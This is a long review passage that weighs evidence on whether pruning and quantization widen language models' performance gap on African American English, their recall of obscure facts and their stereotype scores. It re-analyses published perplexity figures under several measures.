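Even before compression, language models predict some people's writing better than others'. Some researchers regard this baseline gap as the main unfairness, and think compression simply carries it over into the smaller model. If they are right, a better pruning method would do little for speakers of African American English (AAE), and developers would have to change how they train the original model. The main evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who compressed four models in 35 ways each and tested every version on AAE.

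The claim is easiest to state in log-loss. Write G for the gap, AAE minus the comparison text, and R, as before, for the rise that compression causes on each. Then

$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} + (R_{\text{AAE}} - R_{\text{comparison}})$$

If compression raises log-loss equally on both kinds of text, the gap between them does not change. The view can still hold if the increases differ slightly. Suppose the gap is 0.40, and compression raises log-loss by 0.05 on AAE and 0.03 on the comparison text. The increase is disproportionate, but the gap grows only to 0.42, and nearly all of it existed before compression.

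### The gap before compression

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, and a series of smaller models with as few as 44 million. DeepMind tested the models on tweets in AAE and in White-aligned English, which a statistical model had sorted using their wording and census data on where people posted them. Every model had a higher perplexity on the AAE tweets. As the models grew, perplexity fell at roughly the same rate on both kinds of tweets, so the gap did not close.

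This is relevant to compression because pruning also leaves a model with fewer working weights. If very small and very large models have about the same gap, a shortage of weights probably does not cause it, and removing some would not necessarily widen it. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind trained each model at its final size, so training could spread the available weights over both common and rare text. Pruning removes weights after training has settled what each one does.

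A more likely cause is that the models see little AAE in training. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 mostly English collections of training text and found that AAE made up as little as 0.007 percent of the documents. Developers clean such collections with automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most of the filters were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than AAE. In C4, the usual source of calibration text, more than a quarter of the AAE texts may also be unsuitable for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes.

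Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for the gap at each stage of building and using a model. Much of the work used 1,200 questions in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each written in both standard American English and AAE. Nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 12 billion weights, all had a higher log-loss on the AAE versions. The difference ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 and averaged 0.56, a perplexity ratio of about 1.75. Because the two versions of each question have the same meaning, a difference in topic cannot explain this gap, though it might explain the gap for the tweets.

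Yang first examined the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It may keep "building" whole but break "buildin'" into pieces, and AAE text used about 0.07 more tokens per word. To test whether this caused the lower accuracy on AAE, Yang gave nine models the questions one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so changing how words are split when the model is used does not remove the gap.

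Yang next compared the training gradients of pairs of texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 if both texts would move the weights in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. The dialect and standard versions of the same question had an average similarity of 0.35, while two different questions in standard English had 0.57. Deleting 15 percent of the characters from a standard question had about the same effect as changing the dialect, with a similarity of 0.36. Yang concluded that dialect text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text.

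The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since the unrelated questions come from the same set of tasks and partly share a format, which could make their gradients similar. Yang did not train any models, so the result describes how finished models respond to dialect and cannot show when during training the gap arose.

Later training could in principle close the gap, but the reward models developers often use for it are unlikely to do so because they treat dialects inconsistently. A reward model scores answers to steer a language model toward the ones people prefer. Eight of the ten reward models that Yang tested gave significantly different scores to the same answer depending on the dialect of the question, and the favored dialect changed with the subject. On average they favored standard English in programming and AAE in planning.

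The disadvantage also appears in answers from recent models. When Yang asked eight models to reason step by step, all scored lower on the AAE questions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 91.1 to 88.0 percent. Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps. The gap was narrower in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one, but wider in the larger Qwen model.

Similar gaps appear with other texts. Pan, Choi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in several English dialects and saw accuracy fall by as much as 20 percent. Three grammatical features explained most of the loss: "y'all", "it's" for "there is", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she nice". *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) reports that dialect text in German, Italian and Arabic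 also generally took more bits per character to predict than the standard variety.

None of these experiments involved compression. They establish that a gap exists without it, which is the less disputed half of the view.

### Testing compressed models on AAE

For the other half, Xu and colleagues used Llama-2 and Tülu-2, each in 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight sizes. Tülu-2 is Llama-2 trained further on examples of instructions and responses. The researchers pruned each model with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM, which adds gradients to Wanda's score. With each method, they removed 10 to 60 percent of the weights in steps of ten, letting the zeros fall anywhere. They stopped at 60 percent because generated text deteriorated drastically beyond that. They also removed half the weights in the 2:4 pattern and in a looser 4:8 pattern, which has four zeros in every eight weights.

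Each model was also quantized with LLM.int8() at 8 bits and with GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits. All the methods that require calibration data used the same sample of C4.

They then measured perplexity on two pairs of texts. One pair was tweets from the same source that DeepMind had used, with 422,490 tokens of AAE and 502,976 of White-aligned English. The other was a collection of AAE literature, with about 4.7 million tokens, and a sample of public-domain books with 540,182. Before compression, the models scored as follows:

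| Model | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | AAE literature | Other books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.68 | 20.22 | 9.23 | 6.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.37 | 18.99 | 8.55 | 6.12 |
| Tülu-2-7B | 35.13 | 23.20 | 10.24 | 7.45 |
| Tülu-2-13B | 31.49 | 21.49 | 9.32 | 6.71 |

Tweets are harder to predict than books partly because they are short. They average 19 tokens in the version of the tweet test in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which leaves a model little context. But the gap between AAE and the comparison text is similar for tweets and books. For Llama-2-13B, perplexity is 44 percent higher on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones, and 40 percent higher on AAE literature than on the other books. In log-loss, the gaps are 0.37 and 0.33.

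Xu and colleagues concluded that the original models already have a dialect bias, since they predict AAE less well in both pairs, and that compression maintains it. Perplexity rises on both kinds of text, and the margin between them does not shrink. They also concluded that even a model with half its weights removed predicts "standard" English better than the uncompressed model predicts AAE.

The second conclusion, that the margin does not shrink, leaves open whether it stays the same or grows. Whether it grows here depends on whether one measures it as the difference between the perplexities or as their ratio. The conclusion also does not extend to every kind of bias, since the same paper's stereotype scores moved in different directions for different groups.

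Quantization fits the view best. Reducing Llama-2-13B to 4 bits with AWQ raised perplexity from 27.37 to 27.80 on AAE tweets and from 18.99 to 19.23 on White-aligned tweets. Log-loss rose by about 0.016 on AAE tweets and 0.013 on White-aligned ones, and even the larger increase is less than a twentieth of the log-loss gap between the two groups before compression. GPTQ raised perplexity on AAE tweets slightly more, to 28.01. Switching between these methods, or not quantizing at all, would leave AAE speakers with nearly the same disadvantage.

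### Does a half-pruned model still do better on standard English?

The third conclusion compares two quantities: the original gap between dialects and the damage that pruning does to standard English. It is true whenever the gap is larger. For Llama-2-13B, the figure to beat is 27.37, the uncompressed model's perplexity on AAE tweets. After losing half its weights, the model had these perplexities on White-aligned tweets:

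| Pruning method | Zeros anywhere | 4:8 pattern | 2:4 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 25.42 | 27.16 | 40.53 |
| SparseGPT | 22.91 | 27.60 | 45.58 |
| Wanda | 23.11 | 28.62 | 41.18 |
| GBLM | 22.90 | 28.76 | 46.16 |

When pruning can place zeros anywhere, all four methods stay below 27.37, and SparseGPT raises log-loss on White-aligned tweets by 0.19, about half the original gap. In the 4:8 pattern, only magnitude pruning stays below 27.37, and only slightly. In the 2:4 pattern, all four far exceed it. SparseGPT reaches 45.58, a rise in log-loss of 0.88, which is more than twice the original gap.

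The other models and the books show the same dependence on the pattern. Four models, four pruning methods and two pairs of texts make 32 comparisons for each pattern. The conclusion holds in 26 when zeros can fall anywhere, in 15 with the 4:8 pattern and in none with 2:4. Four of the six failures in the first group come from magnitude pruning of the 7-billion-weight models, which severely damaged performance on all the texts. The other two come from a run of Wanda on Tülu-2-7B that may have gone wrong. Removing only 10 percent of that model's weights raised perplexity on White-aligned tweets from 23.20 to 26.28, although the same step barely affected the other three models.

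Xu and colleagues' statement is too broad for 50 percent pruning. It is usually right when the method can freely choose which weights to remove, but wrong for the pattern that current hardware can speed up. It is also wrong for Llama-2-13B at 60 percent pruning, where the lowest perplexity on White-aligned tweets was 40.87. Heavy pruning can do more harm to performance on standard English than the original model's dialect gap does to performance on AAE.

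### The argument about price

Xu and colleagues argue from this conclusion that a speaker of White-aligned English using the half-pruned model could get "better service" in their own dialect than an AAE speaker using the uncompressed model, while paying half as much. Larger models cost more to run, and the uncompressed model is twice the size of the half-pruned one.

For pruning, the argument fails on its own figures, because pruning does not deliver the quality and the saving together. When the zeros can fall anywhere, the model usually keeps its quality but runs little faster, and a file that omits the zeros must still record their positions. With the 2:4 pattern, the hardware does run faster, but the half-pruned model does worse on White-aligned English than the original does on AAE. Even then, if cost is proportional to running time, the whole-model speedup that Sun and colleagues measured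 would reduce the cost of each token by only about a fifth.

The argument is stronger for quantization. At 4 bits, Llama-2-13B needs roughly a quarter of the memory, and with AWQ its perplexity on White-aligned tweets is 19.23, far below the uncompressed model's 27.37 on AAE. The same is true of all four models with both LLM.int8() and AWQ, on tweets and on books. The effect on price depends on how fast the quantized model runs as well as on the memory saved.

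But AAE speakers can use the larger, quantized model too. Its perplexity on AAE tweets is 27.80, lower than the 29.68 of the uncompressed 7-billion-weight model, which takes up about twice as much memory. Someone whose computer can hold only one of the two is better off with the larger model at 4 bits, in either dialect. Quantization can therefore give AAE speakers a better model for the same amount of memory while leaving the gap between speakers of the two dialects almost unchanged.

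Increasing model size lowers the loss on AAE tweets slowly. Moving from 7 to 13 billion weights lowers Llama-2's log-loss on them by 0.08, while the gap between AAE and White-aligned tweets is 0.37. If every further increase of the same proportion helped as much, which is probably optimistic, a model would need more than 200 billion weights to predict AAE tweets as well as Llama-2-13B predicts White-aligned ones. The larger model would presumably also predict White-aligned tweets better, as Gopher did.

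Tokenization also adds a small cost. Many commercial services charge by the token, so at Yang's average difference an AAE speaker would pay for about seven extra tokens per hundred words, whether or not the provider had compressed the model. All of these comparisons assume that lower perplexity means better service, which is open to dispute.

### Newer models and other languages

Llama-2 and Tülu-2 date from 2023. Xu and colleagues chose them because researchers had already tested the pruning methods on Llama-2, and they left models with more than 13 billion weights for later work. Nobody appears to have repeated the dialect experiment on a newer model. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a study of speech models, reviews work on bias in language models and cites only two direct comparisons of pruning and quantization, one of them by Xu and colleagues. Developers have since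 trained models of similar size on much more text, which may leave fewer weights that can be removed without harm, so the figures for Llama-2 may understate the effect of pruning on newer models.

Newer work on quantization points to a similar conclusion, though it does not test dialect. Marcuzzi (2026), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found that quantization tends to make stereotyping and unfairness slightly worse, especially when it is aggressive, and that the trends are generally consistent across demographic groups. The view predicts roughly this kind of small, fairly even change, but these tests mostly concern what models write about people, so they provide little evidence of how well models predict people's own writing.

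Small languages provide the clearest evidence against extending the view beyond dialect. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), researchers used Wanda to remove half the weights of the newer Qwen3-8B, then asked it questions without offering answer choices. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. The researchers had chosen a multilingual test because a single round of pruning damages some languages far more than others. A pruning method that barely lowers accuracy in English can evidently create most of a gap between languages, or greatly widen one.

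Both results may be right. AAE shares most of its vocabulary and much of its grammar with standard English, so when a pruning method keeps weights for one, many of them also work for the other. Swahili probably depends more on weights that seem unimportant on English calibration text. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, since one measured perplexity on older models and the other correct answers on a newer one. Running both tests on the same pruned model would separate the effect of the kind of text from the effect of the measure.

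## The view that the harm has no fixed direction

The two previous views disagree about how compression affects rare material, but both imply a regular pattern. Other researchers have looked for one and not found it. They agree that compression changes many of a model's answers and that most of the changes don't show up in averages. But when they compare several models and methods, the material that is harmed most varies. On this view, a developer cannot predict from scarcity or social disadvantage who will be harmed, and has to test each compressed model separately.

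The evidence comes from factual questions ranked by the popularity of their subject, and from tests of stereotyping. Only the factual questions measure forgetting.

### Well-known and obscure facts

If compression harmed rare material most, a compressed model should forget obscure facts before famous ones. Wu and Semenova tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They describe earlier work on the question as sparse and mostly limited to one method at one bit width, citing Chang, Zhang and colleagues' *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (2025). Their comparison covers 11 methods at several strengths, with 35 compressed versions of each model and 105 in all. The methods include familiar pruning and quantization methods, two newer quantization methods (OmniQuant and AQLM), and two that remove whole layers, one of them ShortGPT.

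The questions came from PopQA and Head-to-Tail. PopQA has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relation and ranks them by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Wu and Semenova divided the PopQA questions into equal head, middle and tail groups. Head-to-Tail has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects, and ranks them by signals such as page traffic and ratings. The models answered from memory. On PopQA, an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected words.

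Before compression, Llama answered 26 percent of the PopQA questions correctly. Its accuracy was about 30 points higher on head facts than on middle or tail facts, so a drop of five points would mean much more for the tail than for the head. To allow for this, Wu and Semenova calculated a retention rate for each group g, and a retention shift that compares it with the rate r for all questions together:

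$$r_g = \frac{\text{accuracy on } g \text{ after compression}}{\text{accuracy on } g \text{ before}}, \qquad RS_g = 100\,(r_g - r)$$

Suppose a model gets 46 of 100 head questions and 16 of 100 tail questions right, and compression reduces these to 26 and 12. The head group keeps 56.5 percent of its score and the tail group 75 percent. Overall, the model keeps 38 of 62 correct answers, or 61.3 percent, so the retention shift is −4.8 points for the head and +13.7 for the tail. The head group loses 20 correct answers and the tail group only 4, but the model still gets more than twice as many head questions right as tail questions.

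The real results looked much like this on PopQA and less so on Head-to-Tail:

| Number of the 105 compressed versions in which | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| tail facts had a positive retention shift | 104 | 93 |
| head facts had a negative retention shift | 92 | 49 |
| tail facts had a higher retention rate than head facts | 104 | 82 |
| a larger share of correct head answers than of correct tail answers became wrong | 93 | 48 |

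Differences were small under ordinary quantization, with every group's retention on PopQA within 5.3 points of the overall rate for GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant at 4 bits. Pruning half the weights produced tail shifts of 16.5 to 28.4 points when any weights could be zeroed, and 22.7 to 39.5 points with the 2:4 and 4:8 patterns. Removing layers with ShortGPT opened a gap of up to 52.7 points between tail and head retention in Gemma. ShortGPT's widest gap on Head-to-Tail was 23.9 points.

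The Head-to-Tail results and the middle facts both cast doubt on the idea that harm from compression has a fixed direction, although PopQA alone would suggest that it does, and that the direction is the reverse of the one Hooker and colleagues expected. If popularity had a steady effect, the middle facts would fall between the other two groups. But when Wu and Semenova quantized Llama to 4 bits with AQLM, the middle facts did worst of the three groups on PopQA, with a retention shift of −15.3 points, compared with +22.0 for tail facts.

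### Do obscure facts really survive better?

Part of the contrast arises because the overall retention rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many questions in each group the model answered correctly before compression. Head facts supply roughly 60 percent of Llama's correct answers on PopQA, so their rate can never be far from the overall rate, while the tail's can. This weighting makes the tail shifts look dramatic, but it cannot change which group has the higher retention rate. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the tail group has several hundred correct answers.

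A low starting score does not explain the result either. Before pruning, Llama was about equally accurate on middle and tail facts. After ShortGPT removed 5 percent of its layers, it lost 38 to 40 percent of its correct answers on middle and head facts but only 19.1 percent of those on tail facts.

Guessing is a plausible explanation for the tail's higher retention. A model trained on no text about a village may still infer the country from the village's name, and compression need not damage that ability. Accepting any answer that contains the expected words also rewards a model for listing several possibilities. In the worked example, suppose 8 of the 100 questions in each group are guessable, and the model still guesses them correctly after compression. Correct answers that are not guesses then fall from 38 to 18 in the head group and from 8 to 4 in the tail. Retention is 47 percent for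 the head and 50 percent for the tail, so the tail's advantage nearly disappears.

Wu and Semenova did not test for guessing, but Llama's similar accuracy on middle and tail facts suggests that it guessed some answers. Middle subjects are better known than tail subjects, so a model that relied only on knowledge should have done better on middle facts.

The last row of the table also weakens the case for the tail. Retention measures the net change, so newly correct answers can make up for lost ones:

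$$r_g = 1 - \frac{\text{correct answers that became wrong}}{\text{originally correct answers}} + \frac{\text{wrong answers that became correct}}{\text{originally correct answers}}$$

A tail score that falls from 16 to 12 might mean that the model lost four correct answers, or that it lost six and gained two. On Head-to-Tail, the tail had the higher retention rate in 82 versions, but the head lost the larger share of its correct answers in only 48. In roughly a third of the versions, the tail lost at least as large a share as the head and had the higher retention rate only because of newly correct answers. Compression adds no knowledge, so these were probably lucky guesses or facts that the model had only partly learned.

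These results are good evidence that compression does not erase obscure facts first, at least in models of 8 or 9 billion weights, but weaker evidence that obscure facts are unusually durable. Most compressed versions that had not collapsed were still most accurate on head facts, so people who ask about obscure subjects still get the worst answers.

### How much a mildly compressed model forgets

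Earlier work suggested that light compression leaves knowledge almost intact. In *The Cost of Compression*, Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023) pruned BERT and similar models by magnitude and asked them to fill in missing words in factual statements. Accuracy fell little when they removed 10 to 30 percent of the weights, but rapidly beyond 50 percent. They also tested two 7-billion-weight chatbots, Vicuna and WizardLM, on tasks that depend less on recalling particular facts: reading comprehension, physical common sense and pronoun puzzles. Their averages do not separate famous subjects from obscure ones.

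An average can also stay steady while many individual answers change. Wu and Semenova therefore counted the answers that Llama got right before compression and wrong afterward:

| Compression of Llama-3.1-8B | Correct PopQA answers lost | Correct Head-to-Tail answers lost | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 7.13 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.3% | 26.3% | 8.45 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 22.6% | 26.5% | 9.29 |
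| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 46.7% | 9.89 |

Wu and Semenova describe these as mild settings in which standard metrics suggest only minimal damage, but their own perplexity ratios of 1.19, 1.30 and 1.39 do not support that. An engineer who saw such increases would probably suspect a problem. Wanda's ratio here is slightly worse than the 1.28 that Sun and colleagues measured after removing half the weights of the older LLaMA-7B. Newer models may tolerate pruning less well. Wu and Semenova also used only 32 calibration passages of 512 tokens, one-sixteenth of the usual amount, which may have contributed.

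The losses also varied widely by model and method. Across the three models, the mildest setting of each method turned between 7.5 and 56.5 percent of previously correct PopQA answers wrong. The highest figure came from Llama with AQLM at 4 bits. Its perplexity was 8.45, the same as with GPTQ at 4 bits, but it lost two and a half times as many correct answers. Perplexity on Wikipedia text evidently does not measure how many facts a model has lost. AQLM's settings may have been poor for Llama, since it oddly lost more answers at 3 bits than at 2.

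Compressed models often gave their new wrong answers with some confidence. Wu and Semenova measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens and adjusted it to match how often such answers were right. After GPTQ at 4 bits, Llama's median confidence in its new wrong answers on PopQA was 0.60 for head facts and 0.50 for tail facts. This difference was not general either, since confidence was higher for head facts in only 55 of the 105 compressed versions on PopQA.

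### Which answers change

The original model's uncertainty is the best predictor so far of a changed answer. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, each in five quantized versions, on 13 English tests of social bias. In the nine tests with fixed options, they treated the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer. They measured uncertainty by entropy, scaled from 0 when one option has all the probability to 1 when all options are equally probable.

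Quantization changed 10 to 20 percent of the answers, depending on the test, when the entropy was above 0.66, but fewer than 2 percent in most tests when it was below 0.33. On one test, the models answered with near certainty that they could not tell, and quantization changed fewer than 1 percent of the answers.

One would expect this if quantization slightly alters the probability of each option. If it moves 0.03 of the probability from the leading option to the other, a model that was split 0.51 to 0.49 changes its answer, while one that was split 0.90 to 0.10 does not. Hua and colleagues also found that more answers changed when they trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, though they note that the training may have altered other properties of the models.

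The result fits part of Tran and colleagues' theory, in which the loss can curve more sharply where a classifier is unsure. But that theory concerns a rise in loss, whereas a changed answer can be an improvement if the model was narrowly wrong before. When a model is uncertain and often wrong on a group, many of its answers can change without its score for that group falling much, because the corrected answers may offset the new errors.

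Rarity could still matter by making a model uncertain. Hua and colleagues did not measure how common the subject of each question was, so their results cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of uncertainty.

### Two kinds of measurement

In one question from the stereotype test BBQ, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a ride by phone, and the model must say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The context doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it cannot be determined. If a compressed model chooses the grandfather more often than the original model did, its stereotype score for age rises.

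Such a score measures how a model's answers portray older people. It doesn't measure how well the model processes text that older people write, or how accurately it answers questions on subjects that interest them. BBQ's questions are in standard English, whichever group they concern. A model could therefore answer every question about Black Americans without a stereotype and still predict AAE badly, or the reverse.

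Xu and colleagues measured both stereotyping and performance on dialect in the same compressed models. The stereotype scores were less regular, but that does not refute a regular loss on dialect.

Damage to a model can even improve its scores on measures of toxic and disrespectful text. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, magnitude pruning brought the rates of both close to zero because the models' output was no longer language.

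### Stereotype scores by group

The older studies conflict. According to Hua and colleagues, Gonçalves and Strubell (2023) found that quantization reduced bias in BERT and a related model, while Ramesh and colleagues (2023) got mixed results from similar models on two stereotype tests. Wu and Semenova report that Ramesh and colleagues also found worse fairness on practical tasks. All of these models were far smaller than current ones. Recent authors still disagree. In the titles of two papers, *Quantization Undoes Alignment* and *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) assert that compression does harm.

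Xu and colleagues found "no clear pattern" across groups on BBQ. Their scores for Llama-2-13B show how an average can hide changes, but the changes are not obviously random. Quantizing with LLM.int8() raised the bias score for age by 9.4 and lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. AWQ, a quite different method, raised the first by 10.6 and lowered the second by 1.5. This close agreement suggests that something about the model or the test made the age questions sensitive.

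A second set of results from Xu and colleagues is a reason to check the baseline before interpreting such changes. They had models continue text designed to provoke hate speech about 13 groups, and an automatic classifier judged the continuations. The share of toxic continuations from Llama-2-13B was as follows:

| Version of Llama-2-13B | About women | About Chinese people |
|---|---|---|
| uncompressed | 8.2% | 10.4% |
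| LLM.int8(), GPTQ and AWQ | 9.3% to 11.4% | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| 10% of weights removed, four methods | 9.4% to 9.6% | 5.1% to 5.9% |

Quantization seems to have increased toxicity toward women and roughly halved it toward Chinese people. But removing only 10 percent of the weights had almost the same effect with all four pruning methods. Seven lightly compressed models produced fairly similar results, which differed from the original model's. The original model's run may have been unusual, in which case much of the apparent change did not come from compression.

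Wu and Semenova used WinoBias, which tests whether a model prefers sentences that match the usual gender of an occupation. Quantizing Llama to 3 bits with OmniQuant raised this preference by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and lowered it by about 4 in those with female pronouns, and the overall score hardly changed. The preference changed much more for some occupations. Pruning Llama with SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern lowered the preference for the stereotyped sentence from 71.9 to 18.8 percent for female secretaries, while the overall score fell by 2.2 points.

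The largest changes on BBQ were mostly increases in stereotyping of people with disabilities, but they do not yet establish a direction of harm. One was a rise of 37.5 points for Down's syndrome after ShortGPT removed 10 percent of Qwen's layers. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −17.3 to +74.4, so the true change could be a decrease. Groups with few questions produce the largest swings by chance, so the ten largest changes out of thousands will mostly come from such groups. The disability results are a good reason to write more questions on the subject.

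Hua and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence that the changes cancel out. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a significant change in 11.4 percent of the overall bias scores, and the significant changes centered on zero. Many answers changed even where the overall score did not. Suppose a model gives 400 stereotyped answers to 1,000 questions, and quantization changes 70 of them to unstereotyped answers and 70 others the reverse way. Its score is still 40 percent, but 14 percent of its answers have switched. Hua and colleagues found that 13 to 14 percent of answers switched on BBQ and another test with fixed options. Their highest figure, 21 percent, comes from open conversation and is less certain because an automatic judge decided which replies were harmful.

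Hua and colleagues' most extreme results for particular groups on BBQ were a 14.1 percent fall in biased answers about short people and an 18.6 percent rise in biased answers about men. They present this as a spread of up to 33 points within one model, but the fall occurred in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and the rise in one with 0.5 billion. The changes averaged −10.3 and +7 percent over the quantized versions of the larger model, and only −1.1 and +1.6 percent over all the models. These averages support the view better than the extremes do, since some large swings are likely among 50 quantized models and many groups.

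More bits did make the scores steadier. Plain rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2 percent of the overall scores, compared with 9 to 13 percent for the four methods at 4 bits. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones, whereas in the multilingual tests they often lost less.

### A possible direction in written answers

Marcuzzi provides the main evidence against the view, because it found that quantization tended to increase stereotyping when models wrote out their answers. The study compared four models under seven quantization settings. On BBQ questions whose context does not settle the answer, the bias score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 3.8 to 6.3 with GPTQ at 4 bits, to 7.0 with AWQ at 4 bits and to 13.0 with AWQ at 3 bits. Across all four models, the two 4-bit methods raised the score in six of eight cases, four of them significantly, and neither of the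 two decreases was significant.

The direction reversed when Marcuzzi compared the probabilities a model gave to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. On a test built from Reddit posts, uncompressed Llama gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability 73.4 percent of the time. Quantizing it to 3 bits with AWQ reduced this to 66.7 percent, closer to the 50 percent that would mean neither kind of sentence was favored. Both kinds had become less probable, so Marcuzzi concluded that the model was more uncertain but no less biased.

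The "cannot be determined" option on BBQ may explain why Marcuzzi found a direction and Hua and colleagues did not. The models in Hua's study gave this option almost no probability. Their typical entropy on BBQ was 0.63, which is ln 2 / ln 3, the value for an even split between two of the three options. Wu and Semenova left the option out of their main comparison. Their study and Hua's therefore both recorded which of two people a model chose, often when it had little preference. Such choices can switch either way.

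Marcuzzi's tests allowed models to answer "don't know". If quantization makes that answer less likely, models will name someone more often, and any existing stereotype will have more chances to appear. A related test supports this explanation. Models could decline to favor one group over another, and stronger quantization consistently reduced how often they did so. Compression may therefore consistently make models less likely to abstain, even if the groups harmed vary.

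Stronger compression did not always have a larger effect in Marcuzzi's tests. One test had models predict from personal details whether someone had a high income, and compared how often they predicted a high income for men and for women. The difference was 6.1 points for uncompressed Llama, 13.8 with GPTQ at 8 bits, and 0.2 with GPTQ at 4 bits. The 8-bit quantization barely affected the model's accuracy on exam questions.

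## Does the dialect gap widen? The answer depends on the measure

Suppose a model has a perplexity of 30 on AAE and 20 on standard English, and compression doubles both. Measured as a difference in perplexity, the gap doubles from 10 to 20, but measured as a ratio, it stays at 1.5. The difference in log-loss also stays the same, because log-loss rises by 0.693 on both.

One could even argue that standard English lost more, because the probability the model gave the correct token falls by more percentage points. This probability, a geometric mean over all tokens, is 1 divided by the perplexity. It falls from 5 to 2.5 percent on standard English and from 3.3 to 1.7 percent on AAE.

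The three views disagree partly because they use different measures. Xu and colleagues published the perplexity of every model they compressed, so anyone can apply several measures to the same experiment. The differences, ratios, log-losses and counts below are new calculations from those perplexities.

### Five versions of one model

The gap between the two sets of tweets in Llama-2-7B, before and after four kinds of compression, was as follows:

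| Version of Llama-2-7B | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | Difference | Ratio | Gap in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncompressed | 29.68 | 20.22 | 9.46 | 1.47 | 0.384 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 30.32 | 20.60 | 9.72 | 1.47 | 0.387 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 37.78 | 25.01 | 12.77 | 1.51 | 0.413 |
| Wanda, 60% removed | 65.76 | 46.90 | 18.86 | 1.40 | 0.338 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | 379.77 | 122.45 | 257.32 | 3.10 | 1.132 |

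The results for the SparseGPT version alone could support more than one view. Its difference in perplexity is 35 percent larger than the original model's, which looks like disproportionate harm to AAE. But its gap in log-loss is only 7 percent larger, and log-loss rose by 7.1 percent on both sets of tweets, which looks as if compression preserved the relative gap. With Wanda, the difference in perplexity doubled while the ratio fell.

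The next table gives the rise in log-loss on each text, with the perplexity ratio in parentheses. It adds WikiText-2, the usual Wikipedia test.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.021 (1.02) | 0.019 (1.02) | 0.025 (1.03) |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 0.241 (1.27) | 0.213 (1.24) | 0.173 (1.19) |
| Wanda, 60% removed | 0.796 (2.22) | 0.841 (2.32) | 0.685 (1.98) |
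| Magnitude, 50% removed | 2.549 (12.80) | 1.801 (6.06) | 1.075 (2.93) |

Quantization to 4 bits caused small, nearly equal losses on White-aligned and AAE tweets. Pruning with Wanda at 60% sparsity hurt performance on White-aligned tweets slightly more than on AAE tweets, while magnitude pruning hurt performance on AAE tweets far more.

In all three pruned versions, predictions worsened more on both sets of tweets than on Wikipedia. The same was true of both sizes of Llama-2 whenever any of the four pruning methods removed 60 percent of the weights, so a developer who pruned Llama-2 that heavily and checked only Wikipedia would have underestimated the damage to tweets in either dialect. The pattern is less consistent at 50 percent, where Wanda raised Llama-2-7B's log-loss by 0.21 on AAE tweets, 0.20 on White-aligned tweets and 0.24 on Wikipedia. It also fails for SparseGPT at 60 percent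 in both Tülu-2 models.

### The larger model and the books

We can check whether compressed models lose more on AAE in general by subtracting the rise in log-loss on the comparison text from the rise on AAE. A positive number below means that log-loss rose more on AAE.

| Compression | 7B, tweets | 7B, books | 13B, tweets | 13B, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | +0.003 | −0.006 | +0.003 | −0.003 |
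| SparseGPT, 50% removed | +0.029 | −0.023 | +0.009 | −0.035 |
| Wanda, 60% removed | −0.046 | +0.024 | −0.099 | −0.009 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | +0.748 | −0.113 | +0.022 | −0.043 |

The results on books mostly contradict the results on tweets. Magnitude pruning harmed performance on AAE tweets much more than on other tweets in the 7-billion-weight model, but it harmed performance on AAE literature less than on other books. In the 13-billion-weight model, the extra harm on AAE tweets nearly disappeared.

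The rest of the data show the same contradiction. The two sizes of Llama-2 have 35 compressed versions each, 70 in all. The difference in perplexity between the two sets of tweets grew in all 70, so Xu and colleagues were right that the margin does not shrink, if "margin" means this difference. But the ratio of the two perplexities rose in 47 versions and fell in 23. For the books, the ratio rose in 10 and fell in 60. In 31 of the 35 versions of the smaller model, the ratio moved in opposite directions for tweets and books. Some of these changes are small enough to come from rounding, since the published perplexities have two decimal places.

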